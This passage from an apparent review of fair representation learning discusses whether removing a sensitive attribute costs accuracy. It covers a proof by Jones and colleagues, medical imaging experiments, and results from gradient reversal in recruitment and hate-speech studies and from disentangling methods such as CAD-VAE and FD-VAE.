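In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) argue that poor results like these should be expected when the test data resemble the training data. Suppose a network diagnoses skin lesions and S is race. Some features of a photograph come from the lesion and others from the patient's skin tone. Jones and colleagues call a dataset unbiased if skin tone gives no further information about the diagnosis once the lesion's features are known. Their proof has three steps.

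1. Removing S changes something only if ordinary training would have encoded it. An ideally trained network encodes only what helps to predict the label, so the training data must be biased.
2. A representation that is independent of S can use only the lesion's features. It loses nothing useful only if skin tone adds nothing in the test data, so the test data must be unbiased.
3. If both sets come from the same distribution, they cannot be biased and unbiased at once.

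Removing S therefore either changes nothing or discards information that would have improved the predictions. Different base rates are one kind of bias in this sense, so the argument covers more cases than Zhao and Gordon's bound. However, the argument doesn't show how much worse the predictions become.

The assumption in the first step is strong. Real encoders often keep information the task does not need, as the pretrained encoders for faces and brain scans did, and removing it could reduce leakage without lowering accuracy. The proof is therefore an argument against hiding S to make predictions more accurate for each group, but a much weaker one against hiding it for privacy.

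Jones and colleagues then trained 660 networks on five datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, covering eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute S. For each combination, they compared ordinary training with an adversarial method and with a method that removes S separately within each diagnosis. When the training and test data were random splits of the same dataset, the adversarial method lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in all eleven combinations.

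They also made three biased versions of each training set by corrupting one group's images, dropping some of its examples or changing its labels, and left the test data unchanged. Adversarial removal helped only with the corrupted images, and only when a classifier could easily recognise S. In those cases, it raised accuracy for the group whose images were corrupted. It helped little with missing examples or changed labels. Parikh and colleagues' test with shrunken outlines on women's faces fits this result, since those labels were wrong for one group and the adversary widened the gap.

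Across the three kinds of bias, the adversary did better where S was easier to recognise, with a rank correlation of 0.60 for one group and 0.56 for the other. Jones and colleagues suggest that when S is hard to recognise, its features are more entangled with those the task needs, so removing them does more damage. But the six combinations with the most recognisable attributes all came from the two chest X-ray collections, so other differences between X-rays and the remaining images could explain part of the pattern.

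Removing S can help when S is linked to the label in the training data but won't be when people use the model. In Moji, for example, the two groups had very different base rates in the training data but equal ones in the test data, and the adversaries raised accuracy by 3.3 points. This suggests that removal can help with more kinds of bias than it did in the medical experiments. In practice, it is hard to know whether a link will disappear, and anyone with unbiased data could simply train on it.

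### Gradient reversal in 2026

A recruitment experiment in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) meets these conditions. The researchers used 24,000 synthetic CVs, each with an unbiased suitability score and a gender-biased one. They trained networks on the biased scores, because employers rarely have any other kind, and used the unbiased scores to check which candidates the networks ranked highly. Each network took as input a short biography, encoded by one of nine pretrained text embeddings, and separate entries for education, experience and other qualifications.

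The experiments used the original biographies and versions without names, pronouns and titles. A classifier predicted gender with 97–99.5% accuracy from the originals and 75–80% from the edited versions. The table averages results over the nine embeddings. The third column gives the ratio of the less common gender to the more common one among the network's top 100 candidates. The fourth gives the share of the truly best 100 candidates that the network also ranked in its top 100, averaged over men and women.

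| Biographies | Gradient reversal | Gender ratio in the top 100 | Best candidates found | Gap between men and women found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0.28 | 67% | 54 points |
| Original | Yes | 0.55 | 76% | 31 points |
| Edited | No | 0.75 | 74% | 16 points |
| Edited | Yes | 0.76 | 78% | 19 points |

On the original biographies, gradient reversal narrowed the gap for every embedding. The share of the best women that the networks found rose from 40% to 61%, while the share for men fell only from 93% to 91%. Here the adversary made the ranking both fairer and more accurate, even though the bias was in the labels. Jones and colleagues saw little benefit in that case. The separate entries for qualifications may have helped, since the network could discard gender information without losing them.

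Editing the text narrowed the gap more than gradient reversal did. On edited biographies, gradient reversal narrowed the gap for five embeddings and widened it for four, so its benefit was less reliable where gender was harder to recognise, as in the medical experiments. Small differences mean little, because the best 100 candidates include about 50 of each gender and one person changes a group's figure by 2 points.

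Error against the biased scores also fell with gradient reversal, from 0.057 to 0.039 on the original biographies, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is odd, because hiding gender should make biased scores harder to predict. The drop is probably due to how Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys selected settings. They chose all their networks partly for giving men and women similar scores, and networks without an adversary may have done so only with settings that made their predictions less accurate.

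The hate-speech classifier by Talukdar and colleagues also kept its accuracy. They trained it on HateXplain, about 20,000 posts in which annotators marked the words that justified each label (the rationales). The gap here is the largest difference between groups in how well the words that influenced the classifier matched the rationales.

| Training | Accuracy | Gap in explanation quality |
|---|---|---|
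| Task only | 74.8% | 5.8 points |
| Task and gradient reversal | 75.9% | 3.6 points |
| Task and rationales | 75.6% | 5.2 points |
| Task, rationales and gradient reversal | 76.3% | 3.0 points |

Doubling the adversary's weight in the full model narrowed the gap to 2.4 points and lowered accuracy to 75.8%. These results concern explanations and do not show whether the classifier's decisions became fairer. The accuracy gains are also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the task-only model's accuracy as 69.2%. This 5.6-point discrepancy is much larger than the 1.1 points gained by adding gradient reversal.

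Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026) also use adversarial training in *FairEnc*, a method for detecting glaucoma from retinal images and clinical notes. They rewrote the notes with demographic details removed or randomised, and trained the text encoder to give all versions of a note similar representations. For the images, they combined several adversaries with a penalty on the mutual information between the representation and demographic attributes. They report smaller demographic parity and equalized odds gaps and strong diagnostic performance. Comparing the complete system with earlier methods cannot show how much the adversaries contributed.

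Together with the earlier studies, these results suggest that gradient reversal at a moderate weight need not reduce accuracy much, and can improve it when the labels are biased against one group. Of the three studies, only the recruitment study isolates the effect of gradient reversal on the fairness of a model's output.

### Keeping what the task and the attribute share

Removing S lowers accuracy because some of the information that predicts S also predicts the task label. CAD-VAE (2025) puts this shared information in its own component, separate from the component for the task and the component for S. A designer can then remove the information that relates only to S and keep what the task needs.

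For example, a photograph might have three independent features, A, B and C, each present half the time. The task label is positive if A or B is present, and the person's group, S, is 1 if B or C is present. B helps determine both the label and the group, so a representation that reveals nothing about S has to leave it out. A head that reads only A predicts positive when A is present.

| What the head reads | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
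|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 0 | 40 points |
| A and B | 100% | 33 points | 0 |

Without B, the head satisfies demographic parity but misses 40% of the positive cases in group 1 and none in group 0. Its error rates are 33% in group 1 and 0% in group 0, and their sum equals Zhao and Gordon's lower bound. With B, the head makes no errors, but it no longer satisfies demographic parity and an attacker can partly predict S.

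Keeping the shared information does not escape the bound. It answers the objection about accuracy for people who want equal error rates, but not adequately for those who want demographic parity or want the attribute kept secret. A separate component, B, makes the choice explicit, because a designer can include it for one use and leave it out for another.

Park and colleagues tested an older method of this kind, FD-VAE, on their nine CelebA combinations. On average, it narrowed the equalized odds gap by 8.1 points and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, while gradient reversal narrowed the gap by 5.8 points and lowered accuracy by 1.9. FD-VAE's advantage is modest, and the two methods differ in more than the shared component. FSCL+, which has no such component, narrowed the gap by 13.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.7.

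### What applies to a stop-gradient

Zhao and Gordon's bound applies unchanged to stop-gradient designs, because it depends only on the predictions and the base rates. When base rates differ between groups, a model that gives each group the same rate of positive predictions cannot be perfectly accurate, even if it was trained with a stop-gradient.

The proof by Jones and colleagues applies to any representation that is independent of S, however the designer achieves this. It covers *FairSplit* if the coordinates that reach the classifier are independent of S. In FairNVT, the task head also takes the noised sensitive embedding as input. With heavy noise, that embedding carries little information, and the proof applies approximately if the task embedding is also independent of S. With light noise, the head can still use S, so accuracy need not fall, but the gap between groups may remain.

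In Shen and colleagues' results, Gate's predictions were among the fairest. Gate resembles a network with an unmasked sensitive branch, since its classifier has full access to S. But it was trained on balanced data, which discourages using S as a shortcut. A stop-gradient does not discourage this, because the task head can still learn to use whatever the sensitive branch contains. In FairNVT's component tests, it was the fairness loss that narrowed the parity gap.

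The measured effects of adversarial training on fairness and accuracy do not carry over to stop-gradient designs. They depend on the adversary's strength and on how well the encoder and adversary trained together, whereas a stop-gradient design does not train the encoder against an adversary. The poor results in Yang and colleagues' comparison therefore do not show that a stop-gradient design would have done better. For the same reason, the link between recognisable attributes and successful removal remains untested for stop-gradient designs.

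A component for shared information would have to learn from both the task loss and the sensitive loss. If a stop-gradient blocked the task loss from it, it would become a second sensitive branch. A design with both a shared component and a stop-gradient would therefore block the task loss only from the branch reserved for S.
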